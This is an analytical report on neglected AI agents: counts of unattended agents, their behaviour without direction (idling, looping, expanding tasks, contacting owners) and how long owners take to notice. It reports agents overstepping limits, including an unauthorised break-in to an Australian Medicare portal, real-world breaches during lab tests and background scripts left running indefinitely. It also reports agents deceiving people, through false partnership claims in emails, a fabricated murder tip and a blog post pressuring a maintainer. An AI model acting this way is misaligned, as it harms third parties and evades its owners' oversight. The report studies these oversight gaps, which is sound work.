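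Microsoft could also count neglected agents across its customers, or at least publish its own count, but it has published only the total number of apps and agents it uses itself. The slides in *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026) list more than 500,000 enabled Microsoft 365 apps and agents, without separating the two, in a company with about 200,000 employees and 105,000 vendors. *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) puts the agents alone in the hundreds of thousands and describes a registry that helps administrators identify ownerless, unused and duplicate ones. Neither source gives the share of agents found to be ownerless.

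If Microsoft published that share, it would probably be lower than at most companies. Slides by Powers and colleagues set out a general policy requiring every agent to have two owners, at least one a full-time employee, and administrators to delete orphaned agents. Few companies are likely to be that strict. The slides also describe Microsoft's current ability to detect risky agents as having "partial blind spots".

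Counting all agents, ownerless or not, is difficult. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) points out that four Microsoft administration portals each give a different number. One counts published agents, another includes drafts, and agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, are files that an administrator has to search for site by site. Orchestry sells a single inventory and so benefits from the confusion, but the numbers differ because the portals cover different agents. Microsoft's usage data cover a shorter period than Arrakis's. The agent report that Microsoft (2025) introduced for Copilot Chat covers at most 30 days, so an agent used once a quarter would look unused about two thirds of the time.

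Agents outside these platforms have no central list. Token Security classes 68.6% of its customers' agents as local, meaning they run on an employee's computer with that employee's access. Other systems record these agents' actions as the employee's own. Of the agents that its customers run on cloud providers, 81% use frameworks that the customers manage themselves.

### Personal agents on the open internet

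Counts of personal agents come mostly from internet scans for OpenClaw, the open-source framework described earlier. The scans look for computers that respond with OpenClaw's control panel, which is meant for use on the owner's own machine. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-mapping firm Censys, found 21,639 such computers on 31 January 2026 by searching for the panel's page title. Most required a token for access.

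The numbers then diverged. In early February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, so the number of agents depended on which one counted. By 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) was reporting more than 135,000.

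In late March, two counts of OpenClaw installations, both based on Censys data, differed by a factor of eight. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks ran a search during an interview and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March and describes a sharp fall since February. The lower figure is the better estimate of live installations because it covers only machines that responded to active probes that day. A broad search may also pick up old records and pages that merely resemble the control panel. More sources repeat the larger number, however, including *ASTELD* (2026), an academic paper on classifying agents.

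These scans find agents that are exposed to the internet, so they don't measure neglect. They include agents whose owners exposed them on purpose and use them daily, and they miss a forgotten agent on a laptop behind a home router. A scan for OpenClaw would also have missed Albergotti's looping agent, which was Codex.

Outdated software may be better evidence of neglect, but only once attentive owners have had time to update. HEAL Security reports that, in SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of exposed instances still ran versions from before the project was renamed OpenClaw. The patched version had come out on 29 January, less than two weeks earlier, and many attentive people take longer than that to update. If a scan of the same machines six months later found an installation that had missed every security fix since January, its owner would probably have stopped paying attention.

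### What a good count would need

Nearly all of these figures come from firms that sell agent security tools. That does not make them false, and Arrakis's dormancy figures would be surprising even if they were 20 points too high. The main problem is who is in the sample. Companies that buy these tools probably have more agents than others, and may have bought the tools because they had lost track of their agents. They may also be more careful than companies that buy nothing. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

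A bigger sample would not fix this, because agents in one company share the same rules and the same IT department. If agents were independent of each other, a random sample of about 900 would be enough to estimate a share near 10% to within two percentage points, and Arrakis had thousands. A good study would need a few agents from each of several hundred randomly chosen companies, including companies that have never bought a security product. It would also need a fixed definition of an agent. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked organisations in another survey how many agents they had, 58% answered between 1 and 100, and the alliance said the answers reflected confusion about what counts as one.

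To count neglected agents, researchers would need to know each agent's last run, its expected schedule, whether its owner still works at the company in the same role, and when a person last looked at what it does. Existing counts lack the last item. Edits and opened logs would show some of the times a person looked, but somebody who reads an agent's daily email leaves no trace on the platform. A more direct test would be to put a harmless, obvious mistake in the agent's output, with the company's consent, and see whether anybody reports it.

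Forgetting is easier to test. Researchers could ask each owner to list their running agents without seeing the company's records, then compare the list with those records. Any agent missing from the list may have been forgotten. An agent that the owner lists but has not checked on for months may be abandoned, and one whose owner has left without a successor is orphaned. Repeating the survey six months later would show how many of the same agents had become neglected and how many someone had removed. Both rates were assumptions in the worked example of accumulation.

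## What do agents do when nobody is directing them?

An agent without direction usually idles, repeats itself, expands the task, or tries to reach its owner. Researchers have recorded all four behaviors, though nearly always with somebody nearby who could answer a question or shut the agent down. Which of these it does seems to depend mostly on how open-ended its last instruction was and on the software that wakes it.

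### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

The most detailed observations come from *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues, led from Northeastern University, ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. Each agent had an email account, 20 gigabytes of storage, access to a Discord server, and unrestricted command-line access. Each agent could edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

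Four of the agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner on the team except Jarvis, whose owner was fictional. The researchers first told the agents to email greetings to members of the lab. They then invited colleagues to talk to the agents and try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

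The team aimed to find possible failures, not measure how often they occur, and the agents' owners were always nearby. The study is still relevant to neglect because the agents never switched off and many of the requests came from people who did not own them.

### Four attempts to start a loop

The study's fourth case grew out of a false alarm. A user had been stepping in every few messages, which kept two agents replying to each other. The exchange seemed endless, so their owner shut one of them, Flux, down. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. In each attempt, someone who did not own the agents made the request over Discord.

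1. The researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes at growing intervals, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date. Every check would therefore change the thing it was checking. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the set-up was complete. Neither script had an end condition.
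3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about recent projects. Flux misread its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The exchange ended after about six minutes, when Flux cleared up the confusion.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation turned into a joint project, in which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also set up a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

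The second attempt comes closest to what could happen on a forgotten server. Ash stopped when it finished the first request, but the second had no end point, and Ash responded to that chat message by creating two permanent programs on its owner's machine. These were ordinary scripts that don't need a language model to run, so they would presumably have continued even if the provider had cut Ash off.

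When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to kill later. It still left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

### One hour or nine days?

The study's two versions differ on how long the fourth attempt lasted and how it ended. In the preprint that Shapira and colleagues posted in February 2026, the two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and stopped only when the owner intervened. In the version on the project's website, the exchange lasted about an hour on 8 February, and the agents then stopped their own relay jobs.

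The shorter figure is probably right. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than 300 an hour for both agents together, and by OpenClaw's figures a single small check-in uses at least 2,000. The website also links its claims to the agents' logs, and Shapira and colleagues had planned to have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check each case against them. The nine days may be the time from the start of the relay to 17 February, when the study ended according to the project page.

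The correction changes how the loop ended. In the preprint, the two agents talked until a person stopped them, which is alarming for anyone who has lost track of an agent. On the website, they stopped by themselves within the hour. The account of Ash's two endless scripts is the same in both versions, so it is firmer evidence that a passing request can leave something running indefinitely.

### Idling

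These agents rarely pursued a goal unprompted, though they would start endless jobs when asked. People initiated most of what they did. The agents mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level two on an autonomy scale from zero to five. An agent at that level can carry out a defined sub-task alone. An agent at level three would also recognise when a situation was beyond it and hand control to a person. A level-two agent may get stuck and wait, and if its owner has forgotten it, nobody will step in.

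GenBrain AI's blog post *The Human Gate That Kept Every Agent Idle for Hours* describes a whole fleet of agents that were running and had work to do but sat idle because of a step that required human approval, together with two other bugs. The founder found out within hours by repeatedly opening a terminal to check. This is one vendor's account of its own product, but the mechanism is simple enough to believe. Requiring approval is a common safety measure, and an agent whose owner has gone can't do anything that needs it.

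Agents can also idle when nothing is blocking them. AI Village, an experiment by AI Digest, gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. It began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day, and had 27 working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a run of short and technically broken sessions, repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Idling also spread when one agent announced that it was finishing for the day and others did the same.

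*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), from Bau Lab, the lab behind *Agents of Chaos*, reports that the agents Ash, Doug and Mira made 707 edits to text files over 335 sessions in 22 days. Their output included a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and a long joint essay on how agents think. No researcher had asked for either. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* adds that the agents once repaired a crashed email connection at three in the morning without being asked.

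These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody asked for the essays, but an agent can write one during a session that a person opened, or when the half-hourly check-in wakes it. The paper's finding is about scheduling, and an agent can do a lot while it is awake and still seldom arrange to wake up again. The lab's web pages are also showcases, and their captions are written in a more excited tone than the paper.

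### Repeating

An agent repeats itself when something keeps triggering it and its instructions don't define when the work is finished. Shapira and colleagues ran into this when they asked an agent to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction didn't define when an email counted as dealt with. They told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days with people watching. If the owner had left after the first attempt, the people receiving the replies would have been the ones to notice the problem.

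Announcing that it is finished doesn't stop an agent either, so the announcement is poor evidence that it has stopped. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash until it agreed to leave the Discord server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still answered the next message because each new message started another run and it had no way to mute the channel.

Agents can fall into the same pattern when they fail at a task. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. The agent recorded each failure in its memory as a software bug, so it treated the next misclick as another bug. Albergotti's Codex agent also got stuck in a loop, which cost money.

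Newer models do better here. Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, reports that Gemini 3 Pro persists through setbacks that made its predecessor give up. Neglected agents may not benefit, though, since an agent that nobody maintains can stay on the model its owner chose for as long as the provider offers it.

### Expanding the task

Some agents respond to a lack of direction by finding more to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each time the agent finished a response, the software started it again with its last note as input. The agent had a memory that lasted between these cycles, and it could send messages to an operator, but it could not act on anything outside. Szeider ran each model three times for ten cycles,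 18 runs in all.

No agent sat still, and the runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, which used OpenAI's o3, began with the behaviour of ant colonies, moved on to algorithms that imitate ants, devised a new variant and wrote a program to test it. It had no means of running the program, so it worked through the code line by line and found four bugs.
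- In four runs, the agent carried out experiments on its own behaviour, such as predicting what it would do first in the next cycle and then checking.
- In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all three of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider attributes this to what the models learned in training, not to self-awareness. He ran each model only three times and kept the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, close to zero, so the consistency is weak evidence of how the models would behave under other conditions.

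The absence of idling is weak evidence too. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, which amounts to an instruction to keep busy. The more useful result may be that none of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

Some developers deliberately design agents to expand their activity. GenericAgent, an open-source system that works on its user's computer, can start on its own when the user goes away. In one session its developers recorded, it started after the user had been gone for more than 30 minutes. Over at least 15 rounds of work during the night, the agent scanned the machine's network ports, found a stock-trading program occupying 939 of them, and reviewed the programs that start with the computer. It also wrote several monitoring scripts, browsed technology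 news sites and looked for known vulnerabilities in the installed software. Nobody gave it a task after it started, but it was following routines its developers had written for patrolling and self-improvement. Their rules also barred it from publishing anything, making payments or making destructive changes to the system. The developers picked this session from more than 500 to show what the system can do, so it doesn't represent a typical night.

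When GenericAgent has no pending tasks, it makes a new list of tasks. It scores each candidate from 1 to 10 on four qualities: whether it fills a gap in the agent's skills, whether it improves a heavily used skill, how useful it seems, and how new it is. The total score is a weighted average, with initial weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If tasks with high scores lead to skills that are little used within 30 days, the system lowers the weight of whichever quality contributed most to those scores.

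This design assumes that the user comes back. If the user never does, the condition for starting work stays true indefinitely, and the agent creates a new task list whenever the old one is empty instead of stopping. The correction also stops reflecting what the user finds useful, because the only remaining measure of usefulness is how often the agent uses its own skills. Nobody has reported this happening, but it follows from the design.

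AI Village shows how quickly a task can grow with no user to judge the result. Kozobarich describes an episode in which the organisers asked the agents to brainstorm uses for a tool that could hire humans for physical jobs. Within five minutes, an idea for a scavenger hunt grew into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, activities across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard. Each addition followed sensibly from the one before. In another experiment she cites, the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

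Free time produced similar growth. In February 2026, the organisers let the agents choose their own goals for a week. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) quotes the opening message, which urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", so these agents had also been told to stay busy. They built archives, dashboards and a handbook on running the Village that grew from seven sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays. In the last, it tried to draw the series together, though it admitted it had not read most of the essays. AI Digest warns that the summary of that week, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, may contain inaccuracies. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that during an earlier break with no goal, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story together and then began planning an event for 100 people.

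More activity did not necessarily bring better results. When AI Village's organisers repeated their 2025 fundraising goal in 2026 with newer models, the agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised less money (*More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026). The organisers put this partly down to the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI.

Expansion does more harm when the agent can contact strangers. Tekofsky reports that agents built on Claude tried to send about 300 emails while promoting a poverty project and a game. Most of the emails contained false claims about partnerships or about how many people were using the products, and only dozens reached anyone because the agents had made up many of the addresses. At Christmas 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. The software developer Simon Willison documented on his weblog that the agents sent unwanted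 thank-you notes, including some from GPT-5.2 to the staff of an educational charity. The organisers noticed and told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. An abandoned agent with a vague instruction and a working email account could do the same, and nobody would be there to tell it to stop.

### Trying to reach the owner

The agents in Szeider's experiment could message the operator at any time, and how often they did varied widely by model. Over a ten-cycle run, Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages, Claude Opus 4.1 sent 7.7, and o3 sent 0.7. Someone always replied, and the agent's software waited for each reply before continuing. If nobody had replied, a Claude agent might have stalled in its first few cycles, while an o3 agent could often have finished all ten.

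A story from October 2026 describes a more dramatic response to silence, though it rests on one person's word. NDTV (2026) reports an X post by "Grok's Therapist", who claims to be an AI researcher and ethicist. The user ran two OpenClaw agents on a laptop, had been ill for several days, and went to bed without telling them. At around 11 p.m., according to the post, one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user. Over the next six hours the agents sent more than 60 messages. They searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's home address, and looked for ways to alert the emergency services, but they could not make phone calls. One of the last messages read, "WAKE UP. PLEASE LET ME KNOW YOU'RE OKAY." The user has since enabled the agents to make calls.

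NDTV's report relies on the post and the user's screenshots, and nobody else has confirmed the events, but they are plausible given how such agents work. Both agents had a record that the user was ill, the software kept waking them, and each agent's message became input for the other, much as in the relay between Ash and Flux. The pleading tone isn't evidence of fear, because a model produces that kind of text when its context describes a sick person who has stopped answering.

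If the account is accurate, two agents escalated over an ordinary night's sleep. An agent cannot reliably tell whether a silent owner is asleep, has lost interest or has died, so a personal agent that treats silence as an emergency could send the police to the home of someone who had merely stopped using it. The opposite failure, an alarm that nobody sees, is probably more common, because an agent's alerts may have no delivery channel.

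An agent may also ask the wrong people for help. During its two weeks of misclicking, Gemini 2.5 Pro published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The Village organisers, who follow their agents closely, stepped in. If the agent's operator had forgotten about it, the appeal would have reached the public but not the one person able to fix the problem.

### Drift over months

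There is very little evidence about how an unattended agent's behaviour changes over months. Szeider's ten cycles would take five hours on a half-hourly timer, and *Agents of Chaos* lasted two weeks. The longest record comes from AI Village, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part for 293 days before it retired in February 2026, but ran for only 928 hours, or about 39 days of continuous work. The organisers also set a new goal every few weeks and intervened when agents seemed to give up, so it was never neglected.

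The Village does show that habits can override instructions. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 repeatedly dropped their assigned goals and worked on spreadsheets instead, in some cases for weeks. GPT-5.2 has not done this. She also notes that each model has a single copy with a single memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from what that copy has written down about itself.

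One likely cause of drift is that the agents keep rewriting their memory. Every 40 actions, a Village agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Kozobarich explains that conclusions tend to survive this process while the doubts about them disappear. In one of her examples, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automatic rejection. They recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other people that Heifer's staff were using it to check more than 100 million people. This happened in a project that included other agents and human organisers.

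An agent that starts each run from a fixed prompt, with no saved memory to distort, will probably behave in month six much as it did in month one. The danger is that its environment will have changed. An agent that can rewrite its own memory or instructions, as the OpenClaw agents could, may drift even if its environment stays the same. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds over six months of running unattended.

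## How long do owners take to notice, and what happens meanwhile?

An agent that loops, expands its task or bothers strangers usually continues until somebody notices. Few published cases have good enough dates to show how long that takes. In the quickest of the five below, the operator shut the agent down after about a day, while in the slowest, the company running the agent took 72 days to find out what it had done.

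How long owners take to notice seems to depend less on how serious the problem was than on how they could find out about it. The owner of an agent that ran up a large bill found out quickly, while the owner of one that broke into a government website did not.

### Finding out from a bill

Albergotti discovered his looping Codex agent from the charges on a Sunday morning in July 2026, just after he came home from a two-week trip. His spending had been low before he left, so the loop probably lasted no longer than the trip. The bill was just under $500, which means fewer than 100 charges of $5. Several days had more than 20 charges each, so there were between two and four such days, and they made up at least two fifths of the bill. Any of those days would have stood out to somebody reading the account.

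Albergotti had Codex write to OpenAI's customer service, then relayed messages between Codex and OpenAI's support chatbot. He got no refund, and he reached a person only by contacting the press office.

The DN42 case was faster and much more expensive. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked the network's administrators on 9 May 2026 to register it so that it could connect and index the network. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the key to his account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, would expire. According to InfoQ (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to AWS and left it to decide what the job required.

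The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and got an AWS bill for $6,531.30. "Bankrupted" is probably a joke, since Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun". The bill works out at about $272 an hour if it built up over that day. At that rate, leaving the agent running during a two-week trip to Europe would have cost about $91,000.

Billing alerts are a poor way to catch spending at that speed. InfoQ reports that cloud billing alerts run roughly a day behind actual spending because they were designed for mistakes people make at human speed. The DN42 agent's whole run was shorter than that delay, so an operator with an alert set up might have received it only as he was shutting the agent down. The key's expiry date would have stopped the agent from renting more machines, but AWS keeps charging for machines that are already running until somebody turns them off.

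It isn't clear that the cost alerted this operator. Lan Tian describes the shutdown before the bill, which suggests that something else did. Many people were complaining by the time of the shutdown.

### Finding out from other people

People at DN42 noticed the agent the morning it arrived because it introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent". They told it to read the registration guide, and when it replied that it couldn't write code without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask for that permission. This was sensible, but it relied on the agent to pass the complaint on to its owner.

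Members worried that indexing the network would mean scanning their machines, and asked for a way to opt out. The agent built a website that recorded how people in the chat channel had behaved. In response, for part of that day, some members fed the agent nonsense and tried to increase the operator's AWS bill by wasting outgoing traffic, although they were the people best placed to warn him.

In the Matplotlib case, the outsiders could not find the agent's owner. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how he rejected a small code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set that task aside for beginners. On 11 February 2026 the agent published a blog post attacking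 him by name, apparently to shame him into accepting the code.

The public noticed almost at once. Willison (2026) wrote about the post on 12 February, and reporters soon began calling. But the agent was still active on GitHub, and nobody had come forward as its owner. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared.

When the operator eventually came forward, anonymously, he called the project a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent was an OpenClaw instance on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator rotated between models from different companies. This meant no single provider could see everything the agent did, so a provider was unlikely to notice before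 he did. According to The Decoder, he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

Nobody can verify the operator's claim that he didn't order the attack, since an operator who had ordered it would have good reason to deny it. Shambaugh takes that possibility seriously. He also considers that the agent may have developed the behaviour from its "soul" document, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. He thinks the distinction matters little to the people targeted, but it matters for measuring delay, because an operator who ordered the post had nothing to notice. Even if the operator's account is true, the six days are only an upper limit on how long he took to find out. He may have known on the first day and done nothing, and he has not explained why he left the agent running.

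Meanwhile the harm spread. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with fabricated quotations attributed to him. It took the article down and admitted that AI had made them up. The maintainers later decided that the code's speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

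That post stood for six days without its owner stepping in, which was a long time, and shutting down the agent then did not undo it.

### Finding out from a later audit

In two other cases, the operators were large AI companies with staff working on the tests in which the agents ran. Nobody was reading those particular runs, though neither agent had an inattentive owner. These cases show how long an action can go unseen even in an organisation with the people, records and money to look for it.

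On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carried them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it might have information, claiming to recall seeing somebody near the scene who matched the description (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

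AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates Anthropic supplied to the police. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and then shut down the testing process. Until then, the process had apparently stayed in use with the same gap in its instructions. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after discovering the tip.

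The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why the site had treated it as spam. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, which seems right for this tip, though that was because the spam filter stopped it. The filter also blocked the most likely route to early discovery, since a detective who followed up the tip might have found out within days that there was no witness.

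In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data.

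Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for security tip-offs |
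| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real |

Australia found out in September, at least 29 days after OpenAI did. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that he wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

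OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, so the known harm was limited. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and for 12 weeks the agency couldn't fix the flaw because it didn't know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could presumably have used it too.

OpenAI's account, reconstructed from records, also changed. In the email of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By 29 September, according to Anews, it was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

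The two companies left the affected agencies uninformed for almost the same time, 81 days in Philadelphia and 83 in Australia, but for different reasons. Anthropic took longer to find the problem but reported it fairly promptly, while OpenAI found it sooner but took at least four weeks to report it by email.

Other laboratory runs went unread for longer. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and found that models had got into outside organisations' systems in incidents dating back to April, a delay of roughly three to four months. The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reported a further case from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. By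 then the company had searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one case in every 120 million transcripts.

Both companies started their reviews because of a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its review, and Anthropic began its July review after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If the break-in had happened in November, the Medicare run might well have stayed unread until winter. The delay reflects when someone had a reason to look more than how hard the run was to find.

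Anthropic now does some of this checking while the agent works. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That could cut the time to notice from months to minutes, but only for behaviour the classifier recognises, which may not include sending a false tip through a public web form, since that involves no escape.

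### Comparing the delays

| Case | Start | Time until the owner noticed | What brought it to notice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex loop | About late June 2026 | Up to two weeks | Charges on the account | Just under $500, no refund |
| DN42 | 9 May 2026 | About a day at most | Unclear; members of the network had complained from the start | $6,531.30 AWS bill, and a day of disruption |
| Matplotlib | 11 February 2026 | Unknown, at most six days by his account | Probably the public reaction | Attack on a named person, then false quotations in the press |
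| Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | 72 days | Internal review | False murder tip, which a spam filter stopped |
| Medicare | 19 June 2026 | At most 54 days | Review after another incident | Access to non-public files, and a security flaw left open |

Outsiders were the quickest to notice, taking less than a morning at DN42 and about a day at Matplotlib. The delay came in reaching the person who could stop the agent. A public profile with a contact address for the operator would have helped in both cases, although an operator who wants to stay anonymous will not provide one.

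A bill, by contrast, goes straight to whoever pays, but only after the money has been spent. Albergotti shows that a record of the charges is of little use while the owner isn't reading it.

Audits found problems that neither complaints nor bills had revealed, but they were slow. They also require stored transcripts of what the agent did and someone whose job is to review them, and most owners have neither. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. A dental practice with a forgotten scheduling assistant is unlikely to have kept the transcripts or to read them.

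### Agents that cost little and annoy nobody

These cases are a poor guide to the ordinary neglected agent, which may never run up a noticeable bill or anger a stranger. By OpenClaw's figures, half-hourly check-ins in fresh sessions use 96,000 to 240,000 tokens a day. If the model cost $1 per million tokens, a price chosen only for illustration, the agent would cost about 10 to 24 cents a day. With Albergotti's payment settings, that would mean one $5 charge every three to seven weeks, and the total would take roughly six to 14 years to reach $500.

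| Agent | Time to run up $500 |
|---|---|
| DN42 agent, at its average rate | Under two hours |
| Codex loop | About two weeks |
| Half-hourly check-in that carries a full conversation history | About three and a half months |
| Half-hourly check-in in a fresh session | About six to 14 years |

The times in the last two rows are based on the invented price, and a more expensive model would shorten them proportionally. Even at ten times the price, the cheapest agent would need over a year.

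Lan Tian mentions that another agent had asked to join DN42, on its operator's instructions, about two months before the expensive agent arrived. It sent a correct registration request, but its network never appeared among those that had connected. The agent may have failed or finished, or its operator may have lost interest. It caused no trouble, so nobody at DN42 had much reason to find out what had happened.

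An agent can do harm without its owner noticing. The Medicare breach, the most serious of the five cases, cost OpenAI too little to stand out, and the victim did not complain because it had not noticed either. The same could happen with a forgotten agent that sends slightly wrong figures to a supplier each month, or copies customer records to a folder with loose permissions. The people affected would have to discover the problem, trace it to an agent and then find its owner. They might reasonably blame a person or an ordinary software fault and look no further.

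The only dependable way to notice problems with agents like these is to check them when nothing seems wrong, by reviewing them on a fixed date or sampling their output. Waiting for a signal works for agents that produce one, but the owner of a quiet agent can easily mistake a lack of complaints for evidence that it is doing its job.

### Cases that nobody reports

The figures above come only from cases that somebody eventually noticed, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. An agent that has been running unnoticed since February is not in the record yet, but if its owner finds it next year, it will be recorded as a long delay.

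An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people left 200 agents running, on dates spread evenly over the past 300 days, roughly the time since OpenClaw became popular. Half of the agents are conspicuous, and their owners take ten days on average to notice them. The other half are quiet, and their owners take 1,000 days on average. Within each half, the chance that an owner notices stays the same from day to day.

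By now, owners would have noticed about 97 of the conspicuous agents and 14 of the quiet ones. The average delay in those known cases would be about 20 days, while the true average across all 200 agents is 505 days. Quiet agents make up half of the total but only about one in eight of the known cases, and even those 14 have unusually short delays because their owners happened to look early.

Real delays won't follow this pattern exactly, and nobody knows what share of agents is quiet. But the direction of the error is certain as long as some delays are long compared with the time agents have been in use. Repeated surveys of the same agents would partly correct the error, because they would include agents that nobody has noticed yet.

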